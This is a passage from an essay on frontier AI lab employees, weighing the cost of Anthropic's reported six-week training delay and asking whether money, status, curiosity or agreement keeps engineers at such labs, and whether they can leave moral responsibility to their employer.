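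The direct cost was probably small. If each of 100 reassigned employees costs $1.5 million a year, roughly OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025, six weeks of their time is worth about $17 million, and Anthropic gets safety work in return. The lost time matters more. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

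No published data show how much rivals gained. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, which is roughly the most that a rival working at full speed could have gained from them. The gain was probably smaller, because some of OpenAI's research continued and Anthropic was restricting its own training in August. Anthropic's delay helps OpenAI and Google most, and judging by the safety index, Anthropic has less reason to fear them than its other rivals. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the delay therefore sacrifices less safety than it would if xAI or Meta were close behind.

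The delay is also short compared with the danger Amodei describes. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* made a similar complaint about an earlier essay, in which he expected powerful AI within one or two years but proposed starting with transparency laws and leaving binding rules for later. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law. By November he was asking for a law that could block the training of a dangerous model, which narrows the gap between his warnings and his proposals.

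### Money, status, curiosity or agreement

Money can explain much of this behaviour. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public in September, had just had two profitable quarters and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the slowdown Anthropic suggested in June depended on other companies agreeing and on a way to enforce the agreement, so making the suggestion required no sacrifice from Anthropic.

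But financial interest is a poor explanation if it accounts equally well for a company speeding up, slowing down and warning investors about extinction. The prediction is clearer for individuals: if money shapes their opinions, those opinions should follow their shares. Jacob Coxon, who gave up unvested Anthropic shares by leaving, doesn't fit that prediction. But a few cases like his can't show what motivates the thousands who stayed.

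Executives who mainly wanted status would make their sacrifices in public, and Amodei announced his in an essay of more than 4,000 words. But executives who wanted to start a race to the top would also do so in public, because rivals can't copy a delay they haven't heard about. A sacrifice for safety that became public by accident would be better evidence against the status explanation than any announced one.

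If scientific curiosity motivates researchers, they will be reluctant to leave the most exciting problems, whatever they are paid. Anthropic's reassignment of staff from frontier research could test this. If many of those employees objected or went to a rival, curiosity about what larger models can do would look like a strong motive. The company hasn't said how many volunteered to move.

The remaining explanation is that people build frontier AI because the argument for it persuaded them. This deserves more weight than critics usually give it, since some founders worked on AI risk before there was money in it. It predicts that people will change what they do when they stop believing a premise of the argument, as Zarkesh did when he lost confidence that Anthropic made the world better.

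Many employees probably have all four motives at once. When the safety argument and the salary both give an engineer reason to stay, her behaviour can't show which one keeps her there, and she may not know herself. She could ask herself whether she would leave if she came to believe that her company was no more careful than its rivals. If she would stay anyway, the safety argument isn't her reason for staying, though it may still be correct.

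### Can an employee leave the question to the company?

An engineer might reply that her employer should answer these questions, because she didn't write the strategy, thousands of other people work on the same models, and her job is to do her part well.

*Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article in AI and Society, rejects that reply. It argues that AI developers are central to the business but that companies treat them as marginal in moral decisions. It calls it morally unjustifiable for workplaces to discourage developers from thinking about their own responsibilities while asking them to create "thinking machines".

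The article draws on the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles, in which a person serves one side of a contest by doing things that would normally be wrong. A defence lawyer, for example, may try to discredit an honest witness, and the usual excuse is that the other side also has a lawyer and a judge decides. Applbaum doubted that a role could make an act permissible merely by requiring it. The excuse is even weaker in the AI race, because no judge has the power to stop the competitors.

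When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. An engineer who improves one part of a training system can truthfully say that she didn't decide to build the model. If all her colleagues say the same, nobody below the chief executive is held accountable for building it.

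In existing studies that asked developers about their moral agency, they saw themselves as responsible for more than their role required. The article argues that they lacked a strong community to which they could submit their choices for ethical scrutiny, and workplaces that made it easier to act on their values. This counts against the idea that developers simply hide behind their employers, although it is easier to say one feels responsible than to act on it.

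The studies concern AI developers in general, so the findings may not apply to frontier labs. Many people are willing to scrutinize the choices of staff there, since some of the industry's fiercest critics are their friends and former colleagues. But an engineer can't show those critics the internal test results or strategy documents her judgement depends on. Most of the people allowed to read them work for the same company and own its shares.
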